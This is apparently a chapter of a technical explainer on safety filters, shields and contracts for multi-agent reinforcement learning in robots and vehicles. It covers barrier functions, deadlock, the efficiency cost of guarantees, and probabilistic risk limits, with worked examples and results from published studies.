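If h starts at 4 m and α is 0.5 per second, the margin is at least 1.47 m after two seconds and 2.7 cm after ten. This lower bound keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

A safety filter applies this condition to a learned policy. The policy proposes a command u₀, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

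minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over all commands u that the machine can carry out, subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh for every rule

The filter leaves a safe command unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the closest command that satisfies the condition. For example, if a machine's proposed approach speed is 1.6 m/s and the limit is 1 m/s, the filter lowers it to 1 m/s.

Every pair of machines adds a constraint, so 20 machines have 190. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found that a joint filter took 0.3 milliseconds with three robots and 16.9 milliseconds with 20, which is a third of the time between two decisions.

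### Two machines head-on

Two machines approach each other with a gap of 6 m and must stay at least 2 m apart, so h = 4 m. With α = 0.5 per second, the gap may shrink at no more than 0.5 × 4 = 2 m/s, which limits their combined speed. If each promises to use no more than half of this limit, each may approach at 1 m/s. Without such a promise, a machine that must allow for the other approaching at its top speed of 2 m/s has to stand still, because the other could use up the whole limit.

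| Gap | Combined limit | Each machine, with the promise | One machine, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 4 m/s | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 8 m | 3 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 6 m | 2 m/s | 1 m/s | stand still |
| 4 m | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s | back away at 1 m/s |

The promise is a safety contract in which each machine assumes that the other uses at most half of the limit, and guarantees the same for itself. This reasoning is circular but harmless, because each machine can keep to its half whatever the other does. The machines don't have to exchange messages as long as both know the gap. The contract lets them move faster than they could without it, but only at gaps below 10 m, because at 10 m or more both may drive at top speed anyway.

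### Braking limits

The example assumes that machines can change speed instantly. A real car at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 16 m to stop. Suppose it is heading for a stationary car, and the filter lets the margin shrink by 20% every tenth of a second. The moving car covers 1.4 m in that time, so the filter does not intervene until the margin is below 7 m. By then the car cannot stop in time, and soon no command satisfies the condition.

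Many filters let the optimisation violate a constraint but penalise the violation heavily. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) show in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* that some violation remains however high the penalty, because deceleration is limited. They compensate with a larger safety margin.

A function h is therefore only a candidate barrier function until someone proves that in every safe state, at least one command within the machine's limits satisfies the condition. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) constructs a barrier function B and proves that it meets this requirement. At every step, a filter predicts what would happen if all vehicles braked as hard as possible along their routes until they stopped. B is the smallest margin in this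 prediction. The filter permits a command only if B in the next step is at least (1 − λ) times its current value, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

If B is not negative now, braking satisfies this condition, because the vehicles then follow the path that the filter has just checked. The optimisation problem therefore always has a solution. Braking is a fallback, as in the Simplex architecture, but the filter first searches for a milder correction.

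The researchers tested the filter on ten policies that they had deliberately taken from an early, unsafe stage of training. The policies drove 16 simulated vehicles on a roundabout or 12 at an intersection, in 60 runs of one minute per filter:

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that left the provably safe states | Vehicles reaching their goal per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | 0.87 |
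| Next step only, same vehicle shapes | 0.61 | 60 | 0.91 |
| Next step only, safest version | 0.25 | 60 | 1.12 |
| Braking prediction, limit split in half | 0 | 4 | 1.21 |
| Braking prediction, full method | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |

When filters considered only the next step, every collision came after a step in which no command met the condition. This is strong evidence that looking ahead to a standstill prevented collisions. The second-to-last row shows that a run without collisions can still lose its guarantee.

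Splitting the limit in half between two vehicles works when they approach head-on, because the gap shrinks by exactly the sum of their movements. When rectangular vehicles turn, their movements interact within a step, so two movements that each stay within half the limit can together exceed it. Xu and colleagues solve this by measuring both movements along one direction, which both vehicles calculate from the positions and routes they broadcast. The limit can then be split safely in any proportion, so the vehicle approaching the other can have the larger share.

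The proof covers only the moments when decisions are made, a tenth of a second apart. Two cars driving towards each other at 50 km/h each get 2.8 m closer in that time, while the required clearance is 10 cm. The cars would normally have braked long before they were that close, but the proof does not rule out brief contact between two decisions, for example when one car's corner passes just behind another car.

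In a further test, filtered policies replaced the drivers of 1,264 vehicles recorded on a real roundabout. None collided, all reached their goals, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. When a circulating car was 1.4 seconds away, the policies entered ahead of it about half the time, while human drivers needed a gap of 3.9 seconds to enter as often. The vehicles could use small gaps because they knew each other's routes and could rely on each other to brake. Some of the gain came from ignoring right of way, because the filter has no rule for it.

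### Computing every reachable position

Reachability analysis computes every position a machine could reach over a given period. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) calls this set of positions a reachable tube. The tube accounts for every command the robot can carry out and every disturbance within a fixed limit. If the tubes of two robots do not overlap, the robots cannot collide in that period.

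A loader with a top speed of 2 m/s can be anywhere within 1 m of its current position after half a second, and within 10 m after five seconds. Tubes for long periods therefore soon cover a whole site. To avoid this, a controller can compute a short tube before each decision and check that every state at its end still has a safe continuation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a filter of this kind, which changes the proposed action so that all states reachable in the next step lie within the safe set. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, points out that such checks during operation need to cover only the current state and still apply after the policy changes.

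The analysis can also work backwards from a collision. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, do this for pairs of aircraft. For each relative state s, they compute

V(s) = the largest value, over all actions of both aircraft, of the smallest distance that ever separates them

The safe set of the pair consists of the states in which V is at least the required distance. V minus that distance is a barrier function that accounts for limits on turning and braking. For two air taxis, with five variables, the computation took less than an hour on a graphics processor.

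Each aircraft solves the same optimisation problem for both commands and carries out its own. If the other aircraft might not cooperate, the filter uses a second version of V based on that aircraft's worst-case actions. As in the head-on example, this requires more distance.

### When two constraints conflict

Two aircraft that could avoid each other on their own can be unable to do so when a third is nearby. In an example by Choi and colleagues, three air taxis start in states where every pair could avoid a collision. But the first cannot keep its distance from both of the others at once, so the aircraft come too close even though all three try to avoid it. Researchers call such a state a leaky corner. It is the continuous counterpart of the dead end in which two machines could each reach the charger, but not at the same time.

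Computing a safe set for three aircraft directly would take more variables and far more computation. The researchers instead prove that an aircraft can avoid all its neighbours if at most one of them is close enough to need cooperation. The proof covers only that aircraft's conflicts, so its neighbours may still get in each other's way. Because the guarantee covers only isolated pairs, the researchers rely on learning to avoid crowds. They train the policy with a penalty for approaching several neighbours at once, while the filter responds to the most urgent one.

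In simulations with four and eight drones, all drones reached their goals and always kept the required distance. With eight drones, a conventional barrier function that ignored the limits on acceleration let drones come too close in 8.8% of the recorded data. In a test with three real drones that had to pass through two shared waypoints, the policy trained with the filter finished in 13.0 seconds. A policy trained without the filter took 25.3 seconds because, during the test, the filter kept one drone away from a crowded waypoint and that drone had to fly a second pass.

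The air taxis were harder to keep apart. With eight merging aircraft, separation fell below the required 1,500 feet in 0.021% of the recorded data, compared with 0.055% for a policy trained without the filter. With 16 aircraft on crossing routes, the figures were 0.056% and 0.058%, so training with the filter made almost no difference to safety there, although it cut average travel time by a third. The cars of Xu and colleagues can always stop, which satisfies all their constraints at once, but an air taxi in this model cannot fly slower than 60 knots.

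### Proved and learned barriers

Some researchers train a neural network to serve as the barrier function. This helps when nobody has an exact model, and Xu and colleagues mention one such method that handles more than a thousand machines. But training checks the condition only at sampled states, and the network may violate it at others. In the drone simulations of Choi and colleagues, a method with a learned barrier let drones come too close in 0.04% of the data with four drones, the number it had trained with, and in 9.1% with eight.

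A learned function can still provide a guarantee if a program verifies it afterwards. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) train a policy together with a function that is at most 1 in every starting state and at least λ in every unsafe state, with λ > 1. The program has to confirm that the function's expected value falls with every step until the machine reaches its target. A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and does not rise on average has at most a 1% probability of reaching 100, so λ = 100 limits the risk of an unsafe state to 1%. This guarantee is weaker than a hard rule, but it holds for all starting states, not just the tested ones.

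Gadipudi and colleagues removed the filter after training. Their policy had learned to imitate the filter, including in artificial situations just before a collision. It had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with up to three robots. In the hardest setting, a standard learner trained under the same filter collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed. The approach also avoided contact in 17 of 18 flights with real drones.

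The researchers prove that a small imitation error limits how far a robot can cross its safety margin. For robots that control their acceleration, however, the error from acting in discrete time steps can use up most of that margin, so the researchers rely on tests for those robots. Even after 1,800 episodes without a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as about one in 600 episodes, at 95% confidence. With twenty robots in random layouts, 3.3% of episodes had a collision.

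### Deadlock

Suppose the two machines in the head-on example each have to get past the other. They slow down as the gap approaches 2 m and then stay there. Both policies keep outputting a command to drive forward, and both filters keep replacing it with the closest safe command, which is to stand still. Each filter corrects only the next movement and does not plan a route around the other machine.

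*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) reports that deadlock occurred with every barrier method tested in a long experiment with several vehicles. The remedy was to detect the deadlock and temporarily tell the vehicles to turn away from each other. These commands also passed through the filter, so they could not cause a collision. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) describes a method that detects a symmetric encounter in advance and slightly changes a robot's speed. Rostomyan and colleagues design the filter itself to include preferences about who yields, and they prove conditions under which deadlock cannot occur.

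All three remedies break the symmetry, much as a right of way does for local shields. In the narrow passage, the loaders cannot turn away from each other, and changing speed helps only before both have entered. After that, one of them has to reverse out. Its policy or a rule has to make it reverse, because the filter's constraints are already met when both loaders stand still.

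## How much efficiency does a guarantee cost?

Two loaders that stand still in front of each other keep the rule and move no gravel. Most guarantees cost far less than this, but published comparisons often merge three different losses into one number. Separating them takes four quantities. Each is a return, the total reward of a run averaged over all possible runs:

- J_free, the best return if the machines may break the rule
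- J_safe, the best return of any policies that keep the rule
- J_shield, the best return that a particular shield permits
- J_learned, the return the machines reach after training with that shield

The loss from the rule is J_free − J_safe, the loss from the method is J_safe − J_shield, and the learning shortfall is J_shield − J_learned. These add up to J_free − J_learned.

### The three losses at the charger

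Suppose both machines in the charger example are at distance 2 with 3 units of battery, and a machine earns 1 point for each step of work. Without the rule, both can work, and the pair earns 2 points. Both working leads to a dead end, so a central shield lets only one of them work, and the pair earns 1 point. Cautious masks, which must be safe whatever the other machine does, let neither work, and the pair earns nothing. In this step, the rule lowers the pair's score by 1 point, and using cautious masks instead of a central shield lowers it by 1 more.

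If B promises to move closer, A is allowed to work, and the method no longer reduces efficiency. If A still moves closer half the time because it hasn't finished learning, the learning shortfall is 0.5 points.

Measuring these losses over a single step can exaggerate them, because if both machines work now, one of them will soon run out of charge and stop earning. Over a long shift, a machine can work in at most three steps out of five, because it needs one step to leave the charger and one to return. Two machines can both reach this limit if they charge at different times, so together they can earn 24 points every 20 steps. Ignoring the rule would not earn them more, except in the last few steps of the shift, so the rule does not reduce their earnings in the long run.

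How much efficiency the method loses depends on the contract. Under the promise described earlier, machine 1 uses the charger every fourth step, so it works in two steps out of four. Machine 2 can go at most five steps between visits, so it has to charge at least once between any two visits by machine 1. It therefore also works in at most two steps out of four, and the pair earns 20 points every 20 steps. If the promise is changed to every fifth step, both machines can work in three steps out of five, and the pair earns 24 points. This contract recovers the whole loss without relaxing the rule.

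### What a better contract can change

A contract cannot reduce the efficiency lost to the rule. If the contract's promises imply the rule, every policy they permit satisfies it, so J_shield cannot exceed J_safe. The operator can reduce the loss only by changing the site, for example by adding a second charger, or by relaxing the rule.

More training or a better algorithm can reduce the learning shortfall. A contract can also affect the shortfall by changing what the machines have to learn. Adalat and colleagues point out that a stricter contract can make useful coordination easier to learn. Such a contract might lower the best performance the method allows and still lead to a higher J_learned.

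The number of permitted actions is a poor measure of the efficiency lost to a guarantee, because it treats all actions as equally valuable and includes states that a good policy would never visit. Adalat and colleagues define such a score, the number of actions in a machine's mask divided by the number available to it, but they do not use it as their goal. Their two-machine example, where only (1,1) is unsafe and (1,0) earns the highest reward, shows why. The scores for machines 1 and 2 are 100% and 50% if machine 2 commits to 0, and 50% and 100% if machine 1 does. The average is 75% either way, but only the first commitment permits (1,0).

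For a small site, engineers can calculate directly how much efficiency the method loses. Goodall and colleagues list dynamic programming as a standard way to find the best policy when the model is known. Running it on the full model gives J_free, running it with the central shield's joint actions gives J_safe, and running it with the local masks gives J_shield. Engineers can then estimate J_learned by simulating the trained machines.

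Most studies instead compare a learner that has a shield with one that doesn't. The difference in return is then

price of the rule + price of the method + shortfall with the shield − shortfall without it

The two losses can never be negative, but the total can be if the learner without a shield falls further short of its own best return than the shielded learner does. The reward should measure only task performance, because penalties for violations would lower J_free and make the loss from the rule look smaller than it is.

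In Brorholt and colleagues' two case studies, the best unshielded policy outperformed the shielded cars in the platoon but did worse than the shielded units in the chemical plant. The shielded and unshielded policies also came from different learning algorithms, so neither gap measures only the efficiency lost to the safety rule.

### Shields that merge and split

Factored shields, which each guard a fixed region, can make robots wait at the borders. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove the fixed borders. At every step, their algorithm does the following:

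1. It groups machines that are close to each other.
2. It gives each group one shield. It computes a new shield if the group has changed, if a machine is about to leave the area the shield covers, or if the shield has expired.
3. Each shield replaces unsafe actions, and the machines that proposed them receive a penalty.

When two robots meet, their shields merge, and the merged shield can let one robot enter a cell as the other leaves it. When they move apart, the shield splits again, which saves computation. If all the robots gather in one place, their shields merge into a central shield, with the same growth in computing time.

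The researchers first tested four robots on grid maps. Robots with either factored or dynamic shields had no collisions, but those with dynamic shields needed fewer steps to reach their targets. The robots with dynamic shields did about as well as robots without shields, which suggests that both losses of efficiency were small on these maps.

The harder tests used simulated particles with momentum. In "spread", they had to reach their targets without colliding. In "adversary", most of them had to reach a target while misleading opponents. The table gives average reward and collisions over ten test runs. All three versions used the same learning algorithm, MADDPG:

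| Task | Machines | Dynamic shield: reward | Penalty only: reward | Penalty only: collisions | Barrier function: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 4 | −77 | −84 | 1.3 | −75 |
| Spread | 8 | −112 | −119 | 10.0 | −118 |
| Spread | 12 | −129 | −141 | 38.2 | −138 |
| Adversary | 4 | −25 | −30 | 1.1 | −23 |
| Adversary | 8 | −1 | −5 | 6.8 | −2 |
| Adversary | 12 | 21 | 16 | 43.5 | 18 |

Machines using the dynamic shield or the barrier function had no collisions. The shielded machines received higher rewards than those with only a penalty in all six settings, but this does not show that they did the task better, because the reward includes deductions for collisions. The paper does not give the size of these deductions for these tasks. With 12 machines in "spread", a deduction of about 0.3 points per collision would explain the entire difference. Some of the differences in reward are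 also no larger than the variation between test runs.

The shield and the barrier function are easier to compare because neither version had any collisions and the rule itself reduces efficiency equally in both. The difference between them therefore comes from the method and the learning. The barrier function was slightly better with four machines, and the shield was better with twelve.

### Why a finite look-ahead is not enough

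Xiao and colleagues look only k steps ahead so that they can compute shields during a run. Each shield has to prevent violations only for the k steps after it is built. They state that dynamic shielding keeps every step safe, but they assume in their proof that a new shield always exists when the old one expires. Brorholt and colleagues point out that looking k steps ahead does not guarantee safety forever.

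With k = 1, the shield would let a machine at distance 2 with 2 units of battery work for one more step, because nothing goes wrong in that step. The machine then has 1 unit left and will run out whatever it does. The solver now finds no shield.

Looking k steps ahead amounts to stopping the calculation of the safe set early. In the charger example, two steps are enough for one machine and three are enough for a pair. But a designer can learn this only by running the calculation until the set stops shrinking, which a short look-ahead was meant to avoid. For vehicles, the look-ahead must cover at least the stopping time. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² takes about 2.3 seconds to stop, or 24 decisions if it makes one every tenth of a second. The look-ahead also shrinks while a shield is in use, so a shield used for all k steps covers only one step ahead at the end.

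A designer can close the gap by also requiring each window to end in a state where a fallback, such as braking to a standstill, is safe. The particles in the experiments above could brake, which may be why they never collided despite the limited look-ahead.

In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues removed the brake action and used a neural network to learn how the particles move. The shielded learners then had safety rates above 90%, better than the other methods but no longer perfect. If the rate counts steps, as its definition indicates, even 95% would mean collisions in one step out of twenty. Because the researchers made both changes at once, it is unclear whether the learned model or the missing brake caused the drop. They acknowledge that errors in the learned model could undermine the guarantee.

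### When a shield raises the reward

A shield can raise the reward by sparing the learner useless exploration. Suppose one in ten random actions ends the run with a crash, and the goal is 30 steps away. An untrained learner survives that long in only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of its runs, so it rarely sees the goal. If a shield blocks exactly those actions, every run lasts long enough to have a chance of reaching the goal. The learner also has fewer actions to compare in each state.

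This advantage is largest when violations end the run and are easy to commit on the way to the reward. It is small when an unshielded learner would soon learn to avoid them. It also depends on the training budget, because a shield reduces the learning shortfall but cannot raise the best possible return. If the reward counts only the task, an unshielded learner with enough training to find its best policy does at least as well as a shielded one.

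### Limiting the average cost instead

Constrained multi-agent learning needs neither a model nor a shield. It gives the team a cost for violations and a limit d on the expected cost per run. Lagrangian methods train the policies on

reward − λ × (cost − d)

and adjust the weight λ as they go:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If the limit is 0.5 violations per run, the current average is 2 and η is 0.1, λ rises by 0.15. If the average later falls to 0.2, λ drops by 0.03. With a limit of zero, however, λ can never fall, because the average cost cannot be negative. It keeps rising until violations stop, even if the machines also stop doing the task.

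Constrained policy optimisation has no such weight. Each update searches for a better policy that stays close to the old one and keeps the estimated cost within the limit. According to Goodall and colleagues, methods of this type usually satisfy the limit more reliably but require more computation. Lagrangian methods are simpler, but they are sensitive to their settings and often violate the limit during training.

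Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, compared one method of each kind with their own, CA-MAMBA, a Lagrangian method that trains the policies mostly in a learned simulator. In one test, teams of units fought battles in the video game *StarCraft*, and each lost unit counted as a cost. With the same amount of experience, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both other methods in 23 of 24 combinations of task and cost limit, and won more battles in 22. In the median case, the better of the other two needed ten to twenty times as much experience to match it.

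However, none of the three methods met a limit of zero losses, and CA-MAMBA met only 5 of the 12 higher limits. The algorithms may not be the only cause, since some battles might be impossible to win without losing a unit. An exact solver could determine whether a limit can be met if the model is small enough to solve, but a learner's failure to meet the limit doesn't show that it is impossible.

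In a controlled test, a team that gave cost and reward equal weight lost fewer than half as many units as a team that ignored cost, and won more battles. A team that gave cost five times that weight avoided combat and won no battles.

A shared penalty also fails to show which machine should change its behaviour. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes three robots carrying a load towards an obstacle. One robot should push sideways while the others keep going. If all three receive the same penalty, they get conflicting corrections and can deadlock.

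Their method calculates how strongly each robot's action affected the distance to the obstacle and divides the cost in proportion. If the violation grows by 0.2 and the robots' shares of the influence are 60%, 20% and 20%, they are assigned costs of 0.36, 0.12 and 0.12, which still average 0.2. The rate of safe deliveries was 1.6 to 5.1 times that of other constrained learners, and traffic flow in another task was 50% to 68% higher. These gains show how large the learning shortfall can be. However, the method still limits only the average cost rather than enforcing a hard rule, and it needs a model of the motion through which it can calculate these influences.

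### Costs outside the reward

A shield also takes work that reward curves don't measure. Someone has to build the model and decide which facts the rules may refer to. In the Pressure Plate task of Adalat and colleagues, the runner's promises can refer to 15 such facts, including whether it is waiting at a door, inside it or beyond it. Those 15 facts are for one robot on a grid of 28 cells with two doors.

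The next step is computing the shield, which took seconds for the platoon's local shields but over an hour for even a simplified central one. Using a finished shield adds little time by comparison. In Adalat and colleagues' six tasks, training with contract masks took at most 10% longer than training the same basic learner without a shield.

Some of this work may have to be redone when the site changes. With a central shield, adding a machine requires a new computation for the whole site. With local shields, the other machines' shields stay valid if the new machine's contract refines the old one. An eleventh car of the same type could join the platoon with a copy of the existing shield. A car with weaker brakes would need its own new shield. If a car has stronger brakes, the car behind it needs a new shield, because the old one assumes that the car in front loses at most 2 m/s per second.

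When a rule changes, the designers have to revise the promises, recompute the shields that depend on them and usually retrain the policies. The new shields would keep the old policies safe, but those policies might work badly. Constrained learning avoids the modelling and synthesis, but it also requires retraining, during which new violations may occur.

### Is a weaker guarantee worth accepting?

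The best argument for a weaker guarantee is that a hard rule can prevent the machines from doing the task at all, as it does in the charger model with rare wheel slips, while accepting a tiny risk lets them work. A weaker guarantee may also be the only option when nobody has a reliable model. And some rules don't justify a large loss of efficiency. For example, a robot that blocks a queue for a few seconds causes a delay that the operator can weigh against the extra work done.

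The argument against it is that small risks add up. Suppose each machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious violation per shift. A fleet of 20 machines that works two shifts a day for 300 days a year would average 1.2 violations a year. Contracts make the problem worse because the machines rely on one another. If each of ten machines has a 99.9% chance of meeting its guarantee throughout a shift, there is up to a 1% chance that at least one guarantee fails. The safety proof then no longer covers the machines that relied on that guarantee.

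A limit on risk also needs more knowledge than a hard rule does. Designers have to list everything that can happen in either case, but for a limit on risk they also have to know how likely each outcome is, or run enough trials to measure it.

The choice can differ from rule to rule on the same site. The operator could use masks to keep two loaders from being in the passage at once, and an average-cost limit to keep waiting times at the charger short. The learner would then adjust λ only for the waiting times, and no value of λ could allow a loader to enter an occupied passage.

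## What can still break the guarantee?

A mask keeps a loader out of an occupied passage only if the shield receives the information that the passage is occupied. The proof behind the mask covers every run of a model, but it no longer applies if something happens on the site that the model excludes. The machines then keep choosing from masks that may be wrong.

### Six ways a site can depart from its model

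| Departure | Assumption that fails | How to detect it | How to absorb it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wheel slips, but the model has no slips | The model contains every possible outcome | Compare each new state with the outcomes in the model | Add slips to the model and keep a reserve |
| An outcome is more likely than in the model | The probabilities are right | Count outcomes over many runs | Plan for a range of probabilities |
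| A gauge shows too much charge | The shield receives the true state | Compare two sensors, or a reading with its predicted value | Subtract the largest possible error |
| A position report arrives late | Every machine has current information | Put a time stamp on each message | Allow for the distance covered since then |
| A person or a machine without a contract enters | The model contains everything that moves | Gates, fences and sensors on the machines | Let the newcomer move in any direction in the model |
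| A machine breaks its promise | The other machines keep their guarantees | Run a monitor for each promise | Keep a reserve or fallback that does not need the promise |

Detection helps only if it leaves time to react. Suppose a machine at distance 2 from the charger has 3 units of battery, and a wheel slips as it tries to move closer. The failed move uses 1 unit and leaves 2, which is enough to get back, so an alarm is useful. At distance 1 with 1 unit, the same slip empties the battery, and the alarm comes in the same step as the violation.

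Sensor error is easier to handle if it has a known limit. If the gauge can be wrong by up to half a unit, the controller should treat a reading of 2.44 units as 1.94 and round it down to 1. The mask then contains only "move closer", and the machine may lose a step of work. But this limit is a new assumption, which a faulty gauge can break.

When messages arrive late or get lost, the design of the protocol matters as much as the delay. A machine moving at 2 m/s can be 1.6 m from the position it reported 0.8 seconds ago, so the other machine has to add 1.6 m to the gap it keeps. A lost message can cause a collision if loader B enters the passage whenever it hasn't heard that A is inside. If B needs A's permission to enter, a lost message only makes B wait.

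A person who walks onto the site can break the guarantee because no contract controls how they move. A loader at 2 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 2 seconds and 2 m to stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 3 m in that time, so the loader has to detect them from at least 5 m away, plus whatever distance the two cover before it starts to brake. It can't detect them in time if they step out from behind a nearby pile of gravel, which is a reason to control who can enter the site.

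A broken guarantee does the most damage when another machine has no alternative to relying on it. In the Pressure Plate task, a holder that steps off its plate closes the door on the runner, and a monitor can report this only after the runner can no longer get back. Abadi and Lamport's rule requires a guarantee to hold for one step longer than its assumption. This keeps the breach from excusing other breaches in the same step, but after that step the machines need a fallback.

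### Limiting the risk of a whole run

Limiting the risk of each action is not enough, as the accidents on the slippery tiles showed. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 10,000 independent decisions is 63%. A machine that decides ten times a second makes 10,000 decisions in under 17 minutes.

The limit should therefore apply to the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that an earlier type of shield, the δ-shield, does not guarantee such a limit. The δ-shield compares an action's risk with the lowest risk available in that state and blocks the action if the ratio is too high. The paper's example amounts to a machine that must pass three crossings. At each of the first two, it can take a shortcut with a 10% risk of an accident or a detour with no risk. The third carries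 a 10% risk whatever the machine does.

Suppose the limit on total risk for the run is 20%. With one shortcut the total risk is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and with two it is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. A δ-shield that allows up to twice the lowest risk permits both, because each shortcut on its own raises the risk from 10% to 19%. To keep the total within the limit, a shield has to track whether the machine has already taken a shortcut.

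### Why the most permissive shield no longer exists

For a hard rule, there is always exactly one most permissive shield. Heck and colleagues prove that this can fail as soon as the limit lies between 0 and 1. In their example, chance sends a machine to place A or place B with equal probability. In either place it can do something safe or something that is certain to end in an accident. The table gives the overall risk of the four possible policies:

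| | Safe action in B | Accident in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe action in A** | 0% | 50% |
| **Accident in A** | 50% | 100% |

With a risk limit of 50%, three policies are acceptable and one is not. The acceptable policies form the same L shape as when two machines divide a rule between them. In any one run the machine reaches only A or only B, so the shield cannot observe what the policy would have done in the other place. The shield therefore needs a fixed choice, like a right of way, of which place may use up the risk, and this excludes an acceptable policy.

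An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible elsewhere. It never blocks an acceptable policy, but it can let a policy exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as unsafely as possible elsewhere. This enforces the limit, but in the experiments the pessimistic shield was no more permissive than a shield that enforces a hard rule.

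Heck and colleagues therefore build a third kind of shield incrementally. They start with one that permits only the safest actions, then go through a log of choices a policy has proposed. They add each choice if the worst policy the enlarged shield permits still stays within the limit. The result depends on the order of the log, because an early choice can use up allowable risk that a later one needs.

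The shield can also grow during operation, but only between runs. If it changed during a run in the example above, it would permit the accident in A whenever a run led to A and the accident in B whenever a run led to B, so the overall risk would be 100%.

The researchers tested four small models with three agents and three limits each. These are some of the results for agents that pursued reward and ignored safety. Each cell gives the probability of an accident and the share of proposed actions that the shield permitted:

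| Task and limit | No shield | Hard-rule shield | δ-shield (additive version) | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone delivery, 5% | 24.0% | 0%, permits 21% | 0.1%, permits 21% | 5.0%, permits 26% |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, permits 21% | **24.0%**, permits all | 20.0%, permits 66% |
| Power management, 1% | 47.9% | 0%, permits 77% | **47.9%**, permits all | 1.0%, permits 79% |

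The bold figures exceed the limit. In the last row, the δ-shield had no effect. The new shields stayed within every limit, but the freedom they allowed varied. When the drone in this model acted at random, they allowed it no more freedom than the hard-rule shield did, even with a limit of 20%, probably because a random agent rarely repeats a sequence of actions from the log.

### Checking a plan for the whole team

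Those shields protect one agent, but two earlier studies limited the risk for teams by checking a coarse plan before the machines learned the details. Both studies used probabilistic model checking, in which a program calculates the probability of an event from the complete model instead of estimating it from simulated runs.

*Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to two simulated robots in a nuclear plant. The robots had to visit every room three times with a probability of at least 80%, keep at least 35% of their battery charge, and limit their accumulated risk of radiation damage to at most 20%. Each visit to the radioactive room carries a risk of 3% to 7%, depending on the route. If the robots visit it exactly three times, the risk limit only rules out taking the worst route every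 time.

The model checker PRISM found a plan that met all three conditions in a model where a robot simply moves from room to room. The robots then learned in a detailed simulator, using only the moves in the plan. Without the plan, they needed more than 150 of the 200 training episodes to complete the patrol consistently, and their final policy broke the battery rule. With the plan, they stayed within the risk limit and, according to Riley and colleagues, quickly learned to save enough battery. This suggests that they broke the battery rule in the first few episodes, even though the plan had passed the check. The researchers warn that the guarantees may not hold if the model leaves out something relevant.

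El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)*, address this gap between the coarse and the detailed model. They give an algorithm that derives the coarse model from the detailed one, and prove which kinds of property carry over. In their test, three robots collected flags in a building with cameras. The detailed model has about 820 million states. Of 1,000 plans that the program generated, only one met every condition:

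| | Required | Calculated for the plan | Measured after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 2 gets caught | under 30% | 29.7% | 11.8% |
| Robot 3 gets caught | under 30% | 17.6% | 5.2% |
| All three reach the goal | at least 80% | 83.9% | 83.8% |

For the first two rows, the calculation used each camera's highest detection rate, so the measured rates are lower, as expected. This caution is useful because the plan has almost no margin for robot 2. If real cameras detected robots a few per cent more often than those highest rates, the calculated risk would exceed the limit.

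El Mqirmi and colleagues tested the finished policies with the shield switched off, because they expected the robots to have learned which actions it blocks. The proof covers only robots with an active shield, so it does not apply to these policies. The evidence for them comes from five training runs with 10,000 tests each, far more than most studies in this field provide.

### Contracts with a required probability of success

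Instead of checking one plan for everybody, designers can give each machine's promise its own probability. A contract in the theory of Klukas and Neary has five parts:

- the events that the machine has to bring about, such as pressing a certain plate
- an automaton that records whether each event may be needed later, is needed now or is no longer needed
- a time limit for each event
- the required probability of completing each event in time
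- a rule for choosing which event comes next

A machine satisfies the contract only if it reaches the required probability from the worst starting state. Two contracts can be combined if they share no events.

The success probabilities of the steps in a sequence multiply, so for an eight-step task to succeed in 95% of cases, each step has to succeed in about 99.4% of cases. Klukas and Neary's program distributes the requirements across the steps so that the machines have to improve as little as possible, and it also assigns the steps to machines. In a maze with three chess pieces, the king pressed the first plate in only 1% of attempts. The program switched to a different route and later assigned two of the plates on that route to the knight.

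On three other test tasks, the researchers trained five teams per task and tested each team 50 times after training. Every test succeeded, but 250 successes per task are still consistent with an average failure rate of up to about 1.2%. In a separate timing test, the comparison methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train, but they also used a different learning algorithm. During training, the program estimated each machine's success rate from 128 trial episodes. Klukas and Neary state that these estimates do not certify the worst case, which their definition of a contract requires.

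Even a certified estimate would cover only whether a machine reaches its goal before the time limit, not whether it avoids harm. A loader that hits a surveyor on the way but arrives on time counts as a success, while one that stops for the surveyor and arrives late counts as a failure. Harm matters only when it keeps a machine from finishing, as when a chess piece falls into lava. A contract that requires 99% success also accepts any kind of failure in the remaining 1%, whether it is a delay or a crash.

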